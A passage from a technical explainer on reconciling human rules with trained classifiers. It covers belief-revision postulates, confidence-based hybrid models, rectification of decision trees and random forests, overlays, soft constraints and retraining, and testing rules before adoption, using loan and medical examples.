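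The inclusion postulate prevents useful repairs. When the employee's rule is added in development, the best repair is to raise the income threshold in "if I > 20 and PP = 1, then grant" from 20 to 30. Inclusion forbids this because the narrowed rule is in neither the old set nor the feedback. The only permitted repair is to delete the old rule, which would also remove its undisputed answer for higher incomes. Rago and Martinez therefore propose a separate version of the postulate for each stage, allowing existing rules to be narrowed in development, both existing rules and feedback in evaluation, and only feedback in deployment.

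The weaker version of consistency requires only that a consistent set stay consistent, so a revision need not repair old contradictions unrelated to the feedback. Rago and Martinez define consistency by checking rules in pairs, which is sufficient when every head names one class. But they also allow heads that exclude a class, and checking pairs can then miss a contradiction. For example, with three classes and three rules that each exclude a different one, any two of the rules leave a possible class, but all three together leave none.

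Under the relevance postulate, a revision should keep rules that have nothing to do with the dispute. For example, the employee's feedback about low incomes gives no reason to remove the rule "if I > 30 and R = 1, then grant". The original postulate was designed for revisions that either keep or remove each rule, so Rago and Martinez suggest a looser form for revisions that can also rewrite rules.

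Uniformity prevents arbitrary differences in how a revision treats proposals. Suppose one employee would refuse applicants with incomes up to 30 and another only those with incomes up to 28. Among the credit tree's extracted rules, both proposals clash only with "if I > 20 and PP = 1, then grant", so a revision must keep the same existing rules for both. If the records also contained a successful applicant with an income of 29 and a permanent position, only the first proposal would clash with that record, and the results could differ.

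Rago and Martinez do not provide a finished algorithm or test their approach in an experiment. They also assume that each piece of feedback is a single rule, independent of the others. But in their worked example, accepting one piece can remove a conflict that the next would have caused. With several users, the order in which they respond could therefore affect the result.

### When only part of a rule enters

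Rago and Martinez warn that accepting only part of a rule can introduce bias. The accepted part may apply to only one group, such as an ethnic minority, although the user meant the rule for everyone.

The loan example shows how this could happen. The employee wants to refuse everyone with an income of at most 30. Suppose the existing rules protect applicants with a permanent position, so that the accepted part reads "if I ≤ 30 and PP = 0, then refuse". The income limit, which the employee meant to apply to everyone, now applies only to people without a permanent position. If members of a minority are less likely to have one, they bear a larger share of the refusals than under the original rule, even though no condition mentions the minority. Nobody proposed this policy, which results from combining a general rule with existing rules that happened to protect only some applicants.

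Relative success would avoid this problem by accepting or rejecting the whole rule, but it would discard feedback that is right for most cases. Another safeguard is to compare the people covered by the original rule with those covered by the accepted part. If the shares of different groups change markedly, the person who proposed the rule should decide whether the narrower version is still acceptable.

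### Letting the model's confidence decide

A third policy is to follow the model in each case where it is confident and the rules where it is not. *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* (Wielinga and Heyninck, 2025) tests this policy on five medical datasets with four kinds of model. Its rules are not human-written but come from FOLD-R++, an algorithm that learns general rules with exceptions from the training data. One simple rule predicts chronic kidney disease if serum creatinine, a substance that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, exceeds 1.2. Other rules are harder to read, such as one for heart disease that has seven exceptions.

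The combined system keeps the model's prediction if the model's confidence is above 0.6 and otherwise uses the rules' prediction. Wielinga and Heyninck chose 0.6 in preliminary tests, after finding that an adaptive threshold fitted the training cases too closely. They ran each experiment ten times, training on 80% of the cases and testing on the rest.

Accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount in six of the 20 combinations of dataset and model, and fell by a statistically significant amount in two. The table lists these eight, with accuracy in per cent. A support vector machine (SVM) is a model that separates two classes with a boundary. The Ecoli task is to predict where a protein is located in a bacterial cell.

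| Dataset | Model | Model alone | Rules alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecoli | SVM | 57.06 | 95.15 | 87.50 |
| Autism screening | SVM | 72.62 | 93.40 | 94.04 |
| Heart disease | SVM | 63.52 | 74.26 | 71.30 |
| Chronic kidney disease | SVM | 91.38 | 62.00 | 93.13 |
| Ecoli | neural network | 92.50 | 95.15 | 94.71 |
| Breast cancer | neural network | 93.57 | 94.43 | 94.43 |
| Autism screening | random forest | 97.38 | 93.40 | 96.10 |
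| Breast cancer | random forest | 96.36 | 94.43 | 95.50 |

The largest gain, 30 percentage points on the Ecoli data, came from combining the rules with a poor model, but the rules alone were right on 95.15% of cases, almost eight points more than the combination. In four of the six gains, using the rules for every case would have been at least as accurate as the combination. Wielinga and Heyninck acknowledge that the rules alone sometimes do best, and say that their aim was to improve existing classifiers.

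The result for kidney disease is better evidence for the policy. The rules alone were right on only 62% of cases, far fewer than the SVM, but the combination was more accurate than either. A rule base that is poor overall can evidently help where the model is unsure. As with the disputed loans, the relevant comparison is between the accuracy of the rules and of the model on the cases where the policy is needed to choose between them.

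The policy can also replace correct predictions with wrong ones. In one heart disease case, the SVM correctly predicted the disease, but the rules changed the answer to "absent" because a relevant exception did not apply. On the Ecoli data, the rules changed a correct negative prediction to a positive one. The two random forests in the table lost accuracy for the same reason. On the autism data, this meant about 18 more errors in 1,410 test predictions. Another random forest classified every kidney disease case correctly until the rules overrode what must have been a single prediction out of 800. Overrides are more likely to do harm when the model is more accurate, because there are fewer errors left to fix.

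### What a confidence score can miss

A threshold works only if low confidence indicates likely error. Wielinga and Heyninck describe an autism case in which the SVM wrongly predicted "autistic" with a confidence of 0.01, and the rules corrected it. If that figure is the probability of the predicted class, the other of the two classes had a probability of 0.99, and choosing it would have fixed the error without any rules. Some of the large gains for SVMs may come from such contradictions between predictions and probabilities, so anyone adopting the policy should first check that the model's confidence scores match its predictions and its actual error rate.

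The nearest-neighbour models, which classify a case by a vote among the most similar training cases, showed no change in accuracy on any of the five datasets. The threshold probably explains this. With five voters, a common default, the winning class always has at least three votes, which is a confidence of 0.6. The rules would then rarely or never override the model. The same threshold can therefore lead to frequent overrides for one model and none for another.

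High confidence does not resolve a disagreement either. In one breast cancer case, the neural network correctly predicted a malignant tumour with a confidence close to 1, while the rules predicted a benign one. The system kept the correct prediction, but its only explanation supported the wrong one. A doctor who relied on that explanation would have had reason to reject a correct diagnosis.

Replacing the learned rules with human-written ones can also leave some cases undecided, because FOLD-R++ gives an answer for every case but a human rule base usually has gaps. In the boosted loan model described earlier, a total of 0 corresponds to a confidence of 0.5 and a total of 1 to about 0.73, so a threshold of 0.6 affects only applicants with a total of 0. Of the five kinds of applicant with this total, four have incomes between 20 and 30, and the employee's rule refuses them, as the model does.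 The fifth has an income above 30, a repaid loan and no permanent position. For this kind, the model's confidence is below the threshold and the employee's rule gives no answer, so the bank needs someone to examine the application individually.

A threshold, like any case-by-case override, changes neither the model nor the rules. Repeated overrides could show where permanent changes might be needed, but someone still has to establish whether the model or the rules were right.

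### Choosing a policy for each rule

A single rule base can contain rules that deserve different treatment. A legal limit should prevail however accurate or confident the model is, because the bank must follow it. A rule of thumb should prevail only if it does better than the model on cases where the two disagree. If there are too few such cases to tell, the model's confidence can be used to decide for now, provided someone has checked its confidence scores. Letting the model prevail everywhere makes little sense unless feedback comes from many people whose reliability nobody can assess.

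| Policy | Presumed right | Accept the prediction | Correct the model | Extend the human rule base | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rules prevail | the person, wherever a rule applies | if the human rules agree or are silent | if its prediction or extracted rule conflicts with a human rule | if the human rules are silent and the extracted rule conflicts with none | a wrong human rule replaces correct predictions |
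| Disputed cases decide | the side with the better record on them | if nobody disputes it or the model has the better record | if the human rule has the better record | if the extracted rule also holds up on known outcomes | a few cases decide by chance, or a narrowed rule burdens one group |
| Model prevails | the model | always | never on the basis of a conflict | wherever the human rules are silent | the model's errors persist and spread to the person |
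| Confidence decides | the model if confident, otherwise the rules | if confidence exceeds the threshold | only after a separate review of overrides | only after a separate review | confident errors stand, and hesitant but correct predictions fall |

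## Correcting the model so that it obeys a rule

If a human rule should override the model, rectification can build the rule into the trained classifier without retraining it. Coste-Marquis and Marquis introduced rectification in 2021 for classifiers that can assign several labels at once. In 2023 they worked out the two-class case, which covers decisions such as whether to grant a loan.

### Six postulates and one operator

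Coste-Marquis and Marquis did not start from an algorithm. They first listed six postulates that any correction should satisfy:

1. The corrected model is still a classifier, so it gives a definite answer for every instance.
2. If the model's prediction for an instance already meets the rules' requirements, the prediction stays the same.
3. The corrected model meets the rules' requirements on every instance.
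4. If the rules contradict each other on every instance, the model does not change.
5. Only the meaning of the model and the rules matters, so rewording a rule makes no difference.
6. Variables other than the features and the classes make no difference.

The rules require a class for an instance if at least one rule covers the instance and all the rules that cover it assign that class. If the covering rules assign different classes, the rules require no class for that instance.

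With two classes, only one operator satisfies all six postulates. For any instance, the rules require "grant", require "refuse", contradict each other or require neither. If they require the class that the model did not predict, the third postulate forces the prediction to switch, and there is only one other class. In every other case, the second postulate keeps the prediction. The postulates therefore determine the class of every instance, so any two programs that satisfy them produce equivalent classifiers.

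When a model assigns more than one label, the postulates leave some freedom in how to correct it. Suppose a model decides both whether to grant a loan and whether to demand a guarantor, and a rule requires it to grant a loan that it refused. The postulates allow the corrected model to keep or change its decision about the guarantor, since the two decisions may be linked.

Rectification is a form of belief change, but it differs from standard revision, which always accepts new information, even if that information contradicts itself. Under the fourth postulate, rectification leaves the model unchanged in that case.

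### The formula

Let C be the condition under which the original model grants a loan. Let T(1) be true of an instance if granting the loan breaks none of the rules, and let T(0) be true if refusing it breaks none. Two combinations matter:

- G = T(1) ∧ ¬T(0) describes the applicants whom the rules clearly require the model to accept.
- R = T(0) ∧ ¬T(1) describes those whom the rules clearly require it to refuse.

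The corrected model grants a loan exactly when

C′ = (C ∧ ¬R) ∨ G

is true. It keeps the loans that the original model granted, except where the rules require a refusal, and adds those that the rules require. If the rules contradict each other on an applicant, both T(1) and T(0) are false. If the rules are silent, both are true. Either way the applicant belongs to neither G nor R, and the model's answer stands.

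The formula's length grows only linearly with the size of the model and the rules. The 2021 representation listed every possible instance separately, so it grew exponentially with the number of features.

### Alice and Bob

In Coste-Marquis and Marquis's example, the bank's software grants loans to high earners who have not repaid a previous loan and to low earners with debts. Alice's two rules, the contradictory pair from earlier, are to grant loans to low earners without debts and to refuse them to anyone who has not repaid a previous loan. The three yes-or-no features give eight possible profiles.

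| Low income | Loan repaid | Debts | Original model | Alice's rules | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | grant | refuse | refuse (changed) |
| no | no | yes | grant | refuse | refuse (changed) |
| no | yes | no | refuse | silent | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | refuse | silent | refuse |
| yes | no | no | refuse | contradictory | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | grant | refuse | refuse (changed) |
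| yes | yes | no | refuse | grant | grant (changed) |
| yes | yes | yes | grant | silent | grant |

Bob's profile, in the second row from the bottom, is the only one in G. R contains the three profiles that lose their loans, so four predictions change in total. The prediction is still a refusal for the profile where Alice's rules contradict each other.

The corrected model lends only to low earners who have repaid a loan. It obeys Alice's rules wherever they give a clear answer, but its lending policy is strange. It refuses a customer with a high income, a repaid loan and no debts, yet lends to a low earner who has repaid a loan but has debts. Both answers come from the original model, and Alice's rules do not cover either customer. Making a model obey a few rules therefore does not make the whole model sensible. If Alice added a third rule, to grant the loan to high earners who have repaid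 one, the corrected model would lend to everyone who has repaid a loan and to nobody else.

The outcome for the contradictory profile depends on imposing both rules together. If a program imposes them one at a time, the last rule determines the prediction. This customer would get the loan if Alice's refusal rule came first and her grant rule second, but not in the opposite order. According to CRIL's documentation, the correction command in PyXAI takes a single rule, given as a list of conditions and a class, so users should remove contradictions from the rule base first. If the rules do not conflict, their order does not affect the predictions.

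### Changing the leaves of a tree

For a single rule, the formula becomes very short. A rule that refuses loans removes the applicants it covers from those the model accepts, and a rule that grants loans adds them. In a decision tree, a program can make this change path by path:

1. Find each path that ends in the opposite class and whose conditions can hold together with the rule's body under the domain theory.
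2. Replace the leaf of each such path with a chain of tests, one for every condition in the rule's body that the path does not already contain. If all the tests succeed, the chain ends in the rule's class. If any test fails, it ends in the old class.
3. Simplify the tree. Remove each test whose result follows from the rest of the path and the domain theory, and each test that leads to identical subtrees on both sides.

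In the running loan example, only the path with the conditions I ≤ 30, I > 20 and PP = 1 leads to a "grant" leaf and is compatible with the employee's rule. This path already contains the rule's only condition, so the program adds no tests and changes the leaf to "refuse". Every applicant with an income of at most 30 is now refused, so the program removes the tests for I > 20 and a permanent position from that branch because they no longer affect the result.

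The remaining tree tests for an income above 30, followed by the original tests for a repaid loan and a permanent position. The answer changes for only two of the 12 kinds of applicant, the two on which the employee and the original tree disagreed.

In the same example from CRIL's documentation, the tree starts with 11 nodes, counting leaves, grows to 17, shrinks back to 11 when the program applies the domain theory, and ends with 7. One would expect the temporary growth if the program first attached the rule's test to all three "grant" leaves and only then removed the tests that cannot affect the result.

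To enforce some rules, the program must replace a leaf with a chain of tests. Take the rule "if PP = 0, then refuse", which Audemard and colleagues use in their distillation study. In the original credit tree, the path "I > 30 and R = 1" grants the loan without testing for a permanent position (PP). The program replaces the leaf on that path with this test, which grants the loan if PP = 1 and refuses it otherwise. The test for a repaid loan (R) then has the same subtree on both sides, so the program removes it. The answer changes only for applicants with I > 30, R = 1 and PP = 0, who are now refused. The corrected tree grants a loan exactly when I > 20 and PP = 1.

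This corrected tree has nine nodes, although a tree that tested only I > 20 and PP would need five. The simplification steps work locally, so they do not remove the first test, I > 30, even though it has become unnecessary. Redundant tests like this can accumulate after many corrections.

Correcting a tree-based model with one rule takes on the order of |F| × |R| steps, where |F| is the size of the model and |R| is the size of the rule. The corrected model's size has the same bound. This is fast for one rule, but each further correction starts from the enlarged model, so the growth can compound.

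### Forests and boosted trees

A program corrects a random forest by correcting every tree in it. In their association-rule study, Audemard and colleagues correct the three-tree forest for $100,000 loans so that it obeys the rule about incomes above 50 and permanent positions, which it broke for the 22-year-old applicant. The program adds tests for both of the rule's conditions to the first tree's path for people aged 25 or under. In each of the other two trees, the conflicting path already tests one condition, so the program adds a test for the other. All three trees then grant the loan.

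Correcting any two of the three trees would have been enough, since two votes decide the outcome. People often measure a forest's confidence by the share of trees that vote for a class. With all three trees corrected, this share is 100% for every applicant the rule covers, whether or not the rule is reliable. Anyone who trusts the model when it is confident would then be treating the employee's opinion as certain.

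Correcting a forest can make it smaller. In PyXAI's *Rectification for Random Forests*, a forest of 100 trees trained on the compas data has 89,814 nodes. Imposing a rule with four conditions enlarges it to 290,854 nodes, but simplification then reduces it to 60,176, a third fewer than at the start. A forest can shrink this way because a short rule can replace many detailed distinctions with a single answer.

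Boosted trees are harder to correct because their leaves hold numbers. Coste-Marquis and Marquis propose converting each tree into several weighted yes-or-no trees, one for each number in its leaves, and correcting those. Applied literally, this method can fail to enforce a rule that grants loans. The two trees of the boosted loan model become six, with weights −1, +1, −2, +1, −1 and +2. If the rule made all six output yes, the total would be 0 and the model would still refuse the loan. The trees with negative weights have to output no while the others output yes, which brings the total to 4.

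A simpler correction would be to add one tree that contributes a large number if the rule's body holds and 0 otherwise. The boosted loan model's lowest possible total is −3, so an extra 4 points would be enough to grant the loan to every applicant the rule covers. But those applicants' totals would no longer be a usable measure of confidence.

### What PyXAI can correct

PyXAI can explain boosted trees but not correct them. According to PyXAI's *Rectification for Boosted Trees*, rectification works only for decision trees and random forests with two classes, and the algorithms for boosted trees and for more than two classes are still in development. PyXAI's *Release Notes* list rectification as added in version 1.1.0 and mention no extension of it in version 2.0.0.

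The notes also record mistakes in the software. Version 1.1.1 fixed bugs in the explanation algorithms that a 2025 paper had documented, and version 2.0.0 fixed wrong predictions and explanations for models made with recent versions of XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees. A program can have bugs even when its algorithm has been proved correct, but rectification's two guarantees are easy to test. The corrected model should predict the rule's class on every case the rule covers and agree with the original model on all other cases. A bank can check both on a few thousand random cases before it uses the corrected model.

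### Thirteen datasets and rules mined from data

The association-rule study is the broadest test of how rectification affects a model's performance. Audemard and colleagues randomly split each of 13 datasets ten times, using 70% of the cases for training and 30% for testing. On each split, they trained a decision tree and a forest of 100 trees, mined up to 100 classification rules from the same training cases, and corrected the models to obey those rules. The table gives averages over the ten splits for some of the models.

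| Dataset | Model | F-score before | F-score after | Nodes before | Nodes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cnae | forest | 0.86 | 0.94 | 2,100 | 39,332 |
| arrowhead (1 vs 2) | forest | 0.78 | 0.87 | 1,037 | 25,144 |
| biodegradation | forest | 0.77 | 0.78 | 12,612 | 398,475 |
| compas | forest | 0.57 | 0.58 | 77,957 | 81,260 |
| german | forest | 0.98 | 0.98 | 5,457 | 56,676 |
| biodegradation | tree | 0.62 | 0.69 | 189 | 97,609 |

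The forests' F-scores rose on 12 of the 13 datasets and fell on none. Two gains were large, at 0.08 and 0.09, and the other ten were between 0.01 and 0.05.

The forest for the German credit data is the exception. Its F-score is misleading because the forest almost always predicted the larger class. Its G-mean, which is high only if a model recognises both classes well, was 0.02 both before and after the correction. All 100 mined rules changed the forest and its size grew tenfold, but it still could not recognise the smaller class.

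Correction often made the models much larger. The biodegradation forest became more than 30 times larger for a gain of 0.01, and the corrections took almost nine minutes. The decision tree for the same data grew from 189 nodes to almost 98,000. Audemard and colleagues treat 50 nodes as the most a person can read. Only four of the 26 models, all decision trees, were within this limit before correction, and they stayed within it afterwards. The growth also makes explanations slower, but only by a small amount of time. A majoritary reason for the biodegradation forest took about 1.06 seconds instead of 0.09.

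These results are weak evidence about human-written rules, because the rules tested were mined from the models' own training data and add no outside knowledge. The gains mean that the trees had not used some regularities in that data. They may also be partly due to the default training settings, since a carefully tuned forest might have improved less. Human-written rules could help more, because they can contain knowledge missing from the data. They could also do harm, because nobody has filtered them for exceptions, as the researchers did with the mined rules.

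### Shorter explanations, with a condition

To shorten explanations, the researchers added mined rules to the domain theory. These rules link features to each other rather than to a class. In the loan forest, for example, one explanation for granting the loan is "over 25, not over 60, income above 50". Suppose everyone in the data between those ages earns more than 50. Adding that rule to the domain theory makes the income condition redundant, so the explanation shrinks to "over 25 and not over 60".

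With up to 100,000 such rules, explanations of the forests' predictions became shorter by between 0% (on the balance data) and 96.7% (on cnae). The reduction was 7.4% on compas and 0.8% on german. With only 100 rules, the reduction on cnae was 16.8%.

The shorter explanations hold only for cases that fit the mined regularities, and the researchers left out test cases that didn't fit them. A 30-year-old with a temporary job and an income of 40 satisfies "over 25 and not over 60", but two of the three trees refuse the loan. Comparing the shortened rule with a human rule could therefore produce a conflict over applicants whom the model treats as the person would. For reconciliation, it is safer to include in the domain theory only links that are certain, such as those between two thresholds on income.

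### Rectification against retraining

Retraining is the more familiar way to correct a model. The bank adds the right answers to the training data and trains a new model on the expanded data. This works with any kind of model and needs no special algorithm, but it may leave the error in place. If the data contain 30 past customers with the same profile as Bob, all labelled "refuse", adding one case labelled "grant" will not change the model's prediction for him.

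Audemard and colleagues compared the two methods in the distillation study, where they corrected a decision tree with rules extracted from a boosted model. Each time the two models disagreed, rectification imposed the extracted rule on the tree, while retraining removed the training cases that contradicted the rule, added a random sample of artificial cases that obeyed it, and learned a new tree. The table gives the median agreement between trees of unlimited depth and the boosted model. The last columns compare the trees at the step where rectification had removed every disagreement.

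| Dataset | Agreement at start | After one retraining | After one rectification | Retraining, end | Rectification, end | Nodes, retrained | Nodes, rectified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank | 88.76% | 89.60% | 88.83% | 94.17% | 100% | 941 | 12,273 |
| biodegradation | 85.01% | 83.28% | 85.33% | 90.85% | 100% | 339 | 76,331 |
| contraceptive | 71.49% | 85.29% | 71.94% | 94.57% | 100% | 559 | 4,543 |
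| compas | 86.28% | 99.62% | 87.87% | 99.64% | 100% | 341 | 465 |
| breast-tumor | 64.53% | 73.25% | 65.69% | 77.90% | 100% | 103 | 799 |

Rectification reached full agreement on all 13 datasets, while retraining did not reach it on any. A case corrected in one round of retraining could go wrong again in a later round. When the researchers limited the depth of the trees to avoid overfitting, retraining lowered agreement on six datasets. On biodegradation, agreement fell from 86.75% to 76.34%.

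The 100% agreement is weaker evidence for rectification than it seems, because the researchers measured it on the same cases that had triggered the corrections. A proof provides better support. Every imposed rule is faithful to the boosted model, so each correction removes at least one disagreement with that model and cannot create a new one on any input. There is no similar guarantee for human rules, because a human rule may be wrong and imposing it could introduce new errors.

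Retraining did better at first. After one correction, it was ahead on nine of the 13 datasets, by more than ten percentage points on contraceptive and compas. A retrained tree can generalize from a correction to cases outside the rule, which rectification never does. Retraining may therefore suit someone who has time for only one or two corrections and wants better predictions overall rather than obedience to a particular rule.

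Rectification was much faster than retraining. In the longer version of the study by Audemard and colleagues, all the corrections on the bank data took 13 seconds in total, while retraining took more than two hours. But rectification made the trees much larger, except on a few datasets such as compas, where the corrected tree had less than half as many nodes as the original.

Distillation also gets around PyXAI's lack of support for correcting boosted trees, since a bank can distil its boosted model into a decision tree and then impose human rules on the tree. The tree is easier to explain too. The search for a sufficient reason exceeded three minutes on 54 of 100 cases for the boosted bank model, but took 0.6 seconds on average for the distilled tree and never timed out. However, the tree may still differ from the boosted model on cases that have not come up yet.

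Neither study measures what happens to accuracy when a person's rules correct a model. In 2023, Coste-Marquis and Marquis left two questions for future work: how the accuracy gains from rectification and retraining compare, and how to handle expert knowledge that may be faulty. The distillation study answers the first only for a setting where the corrections are right by definition.

### Leaving the model alone: overlays

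An overlay is a separate layer of rules in front of the model. If a rule covers the applicant, the software returns the rule's class, and otherwise it returns the model's prediction. For rules that do not contradict each other, this gives the same predictions as rectification. An overlay works with any model, including a neural network or a supplier's product whose internals the bank cannot access. The system by Wielinga and Heyninck is a variant in which the rules override the model only if the model's confidence is low.

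Putting the employee's rule in front of the original credit tree and rectifying the tree lead to different explanations. Suppose the bank puts the rule in front. An applicant with an income of 40, a permanent position and no repaid loan gets the loan, and a program that explains the tree may give the reason "I > 20 and PP = 1". That reason is correct for the tree alone, but the whole system now refuses an applicant with an income of 25 and a permanent position. After rectification, the only reason left for the first applicant is "I > 30 and PP = 1", and every applicant who meets those conditions gets the loan.

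A rule is easier to withdraw from an overlay than from a rectified model, because the bank only has to delete it from the list. The rectified credit tree no longer contains the test for an income above 20, and it doesn't show which applicants with incomes between 20 and 30 used to get loans. A bank that rectifies a model should therefore keep the original and a list of the imposed rules, so that it can rebuild the model without any one of them.

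Overlays suit temporary rules, such as a freeze on lending to one industry, and models the bank cannot change. Rectification is better if the rule is permanent and people will rely on explanations of the model's decisions.

### Letting the data argue back: soft constraints

Rectification and overlays enforce a rule without exceptions, whereas a soft constraint allows exceptions but penalises them. During training, the program minimises the usual error plus a penalty, λ, for each case on which the model breaks the rule.

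Suppose the training data contain 100 applicants with a permanent position and an income between 20 and 30, and 70 of them repaid their loans. If the model treats them all alike, granting the loans causes 30 errors and refusing them causes 70. The employee's rule requires a refusal, so granting also adds a penalty of 100λ. The model will refuse only if 70 is less than 30 + 100λ, so λ must exceed 0.4. If only 55 of the 100 had repaid, a λ above 0.1 would be enough. The weight λ thus determines how strong the evidence against a rule must be before the model breaks it.

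A training penalty suits rules of thumb that are usually right, but it is a poor way to implement a legal limit. The network that Sirocchi and colleagues trained with extra weight on a clinical protocol still missed some of the cases that the protocol classified correctly. The penalty also has no direct effect where there are no training cases. If the bank has never had an applicant with a permanent position and an income between 20 and 30, no penalty is applied for breaking the rule there, unless the program adds artificial applicants. Rectification needs no data, which is an advantage for new laws and rare cases. CoExplain, a system in which users edit a model's rules, jointly optimises agreement with the user and fit to the data.

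### Correcting by example

Sometimes the person knows that a prediction is wrong but cannot state a general rule. They could still use rectification with a rule that describes the single case in full. For Bob, the rule "if low income, loan repaid and no debts, then grant" would change only one of the eight profiles. But in a model with 50 features, such a rule might never apply to another customer.

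Editing, which Coste-Marquis and Marquis describe as a separate kind of correction, starts from examples and counterexamples. The edited classifier must take account of the new evidence, but unlike a rectified one, it may also change its predictions for other instances. This makes editing better suited to learning gradually from a stream of cases. So far, work on editing has produced postulates for how a classifier should respond to new examples, but no algorithms for making the change. In practice, someone with many corrected cases and no rule has to retrain the model and should then check whether it classifies those cases correctly.

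Retraining also removes earlier rectifications. When the bank trains next year's model on new data, the model may no longer refuse applicants with an income of at most 30. The bank has to impose the employee's rule again, but should first check whether the latest outcomes still support it.

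## Adding a model's rule to the human rule base

When the human rule base doesn't cover a case, a person can also adopt a rule from the model. A bank employee with no rule for incomes above 30 could take one from the credit tree and apply it to future applicants, even without the software.

However, a faithful rule only describes the model, and the model may be wrong about the world. Explanation tools can blur this difference. For example, *RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) presents a surrogate rule list in which a rule's confidence is the probability that the rule is true according to the model. A rule with 99% confidence can therefore still be wrong about most borrowers. People reading such a figure need to know whether it compares the rule with the model or with real outcomes.

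Before adopting a rule, the employee should first check that it does not conflict with any existing rule, then that it holds on enough labelled cases the model did not train on, and finally that an expert can give a plausible reason for it. The employee should also record where the rule came from.

### From eight kinds of applicant to twelve

The conflict check comes first because it needs no data. It also shows why the employee should correct the tree before taking rules from it. For an applicant with an income of 40, a repaid loan and a permanent position, a reason extracted from the uncorrected tree can have an income threshold of 20, which conflicts with the employee's rule to refuse everyone with an income of at most 30.

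The corrected tree has only four sufficient reasons: the employee's rule and the three rules that filled the gap earlier. The table shows what each one adds.

| Rule | Kinds covered | Kinds added | Kinds decided, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If I ≤ 30, then refuse (employee) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| If I > 30 and R = 1, then grant | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| If I > 30 and PP = 1, then grant | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| If R = 0 and PP = 0, then refuse | 3 | 1 | 12 |

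Earlier rules already decide some of the applicants that the last two rules cover, so those two rules add fewer new decisions. Nothing so far indicates that the new decisions are right, so full coverage is not a goal in itself.

### Testing the rules on real outcomes

In the earlier example of 1,000 past loans, 200 went to people with incomes of 30 or less. Suppose the model did not train on any of these loans, and the other 800 turned out as follows.

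| Borrowers with I > 30 | Loans | Repaid | Share repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous loan repaid, permanent position | 400 | 376 | 94% |
| Permanent position only | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Previous loan repaid only | 150 | 114 | 76% |
| Neither | 50 | 30 | 60% |

Suppose also that the employee wants a rule to be right at least 85% of the time. The rule about repaid loans covers 550 borrowers, of whom 89% repaid, and the rule about permanent positions covers 600, of whom 93% repaid. Both rules pass overall, but they share the 400 safest borrowers. If the employee has already adopted the rule about permanent positions, the rule about repaid loans decides only 150 more cases and is right on just 76% of them. If the employee adopts the rules in the opposite order, the rule about repaid loans passes at 89% despite this weak group. Each rule should therefore also be right at least 85% of the time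 on the cases that it alone decides.

The refusal rule fails too. It covers 50 more borrowers, of whom only 20 defaulted, so it is right 40% of the time. By this standard, the employee should adopt only "if I > 30 and PP = 1, then grant" and judge the remaining applicants individually. The rules would then decide 10 kinds of applicant. The standard should depend on costs. If a default costs the bank far more than a repaid loan earns, a refusal rule can be worth having even if it is wrong more often than right.

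Small samples need more caution. If 18 of 20 borrowers repaid, the observed share is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 72%, the lower limit at 95% confidence. Choosing the best of many candidate rules makes overestimating the rate more likely, because some score well by luck.

In *Selection-Aware Certification of Client-Constrained Fraud Rule Portfolios Under Synthetic Distribution Shift*, Pande and Zeng (2026) tested a remedy on artificial fraud data. They formed all 385 combinations of up to four rules from ten candidates, counting each transaction once however many rules flagged it. They approved a combination only if its lower limit, adjusted for the 385 comparisons, met the client's minimum.

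| Validation cases | Selection by | Approved a combination | Approved combinations that fell short on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | observed score | 97.5% | 20.6% |
| 1,500 | adjusted lower limit | 61.3% | 0% |
| 15,000 | observed score | 96.7% | 9.9% |
| 15,000 | adjusted lower limit | 90.2% | 0% |

The stricter test makes little difference when data are plentiful. In the loan example, the lower limit for the rule about permanent positions is still about 90% after an adjustment for three candidates. But the method assumes that future cases resemble past ones, and when Pande and Zeng changed the later data, approved combinations could also fall short.

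Test cases also become less reliable the more often they are used to choose rules. *RuleChef* (2026) describes software that merges and tightens rules and reverts any change that lowers the score on held-out data. This is a sensible safeguard, but after many such decisions on the same cases, the surviving rules partly fit chance features of that sample, so a final test needs new cases.

### How general a rule to adopt

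A rule with fewer conditions covers more cases but risks capturing more from the wrong class. Sciacca, Grasso and colleagues (2025), in *Deriving and Visualizing Predictive Rules for Disease Risk*, measure this effect for each condition. A rule's covering is the share of its own class that it captures, and its error is the share of the other class that it captures by mistake. Removing a condition never lowers either figure. If the error barely rises, the condition did little to exclude the other class.

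Of all 1,000 borrowers, 780 repaid and 220 defaulted, which gives these figures for three versions of the same rule:

| Rule for granting a loan | Loans | Share repaid | Covering | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I > 30, R = 1 and PP = 1 | 400 | 94% | 48% | 11% |
| I > 30 and PP = 1 | 600 | 93% | 71% | 20% |
| I > 30 | 800 | 87.5% | 90% | 45% |

The version with three conditions is about one percentage point more accurate but covers a third fewer loans, so the extra condition is hardly worth adding. The version with one condition still meets the 85% standard on average, but only 72% of the 200 loans it adds are repaid, and its error more than doubles. It is also no longer faithful, because the tree rejects high earners who have neither a repaid loan nor a permanent position. When a person shortens an extracted rule so far that it no longer matches the model's decisions, the shortened rule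 is a new hypothesis and needs its own test.

A rule can be too general even when it draws on expert knowledge. In a case from *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026), a language model wrote a diagnostic rule from statistics and medical knowledge. The first version found about 95% of the patients with the condition but correctly cleared only about 15% of those without it. Nine revisions, guided by validation results, narrowed the rule.

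Another approach is to start with a general rule and add exceptions as they come up. In ripple-down rules, which *Implementing Knowledge Representation and Reasoning with Object Oriented Design* (2026) builds into a software library, the program prompts the expert for a distinguishing condition whenever a rule gives a wrong answer. For example, when a rule for drawers also matches a door, the expert adds that a door is larger than one metre. This suits categories with definite boundaries. In lending, however, if 93% of the borrowers a rule covers repay, a single default does not mean that the rule lacks a condition, and adding an exception for every default would produce a rule base that fits only past loans.

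### A reason that an expert can state

A rule can pass every statistical test and still be dangerous to adopt. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, recall a model for pneumonia patients that predicted a lower risk of death for those with asthma. The pattern was real, because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A doctor who adopted the rule "if asthma, then low risk" might withhold the treatment that had lowered the risk. New data from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because new patients with asthma received the same care. To recognize the problem, a reviewer has to know why the pattern exists.

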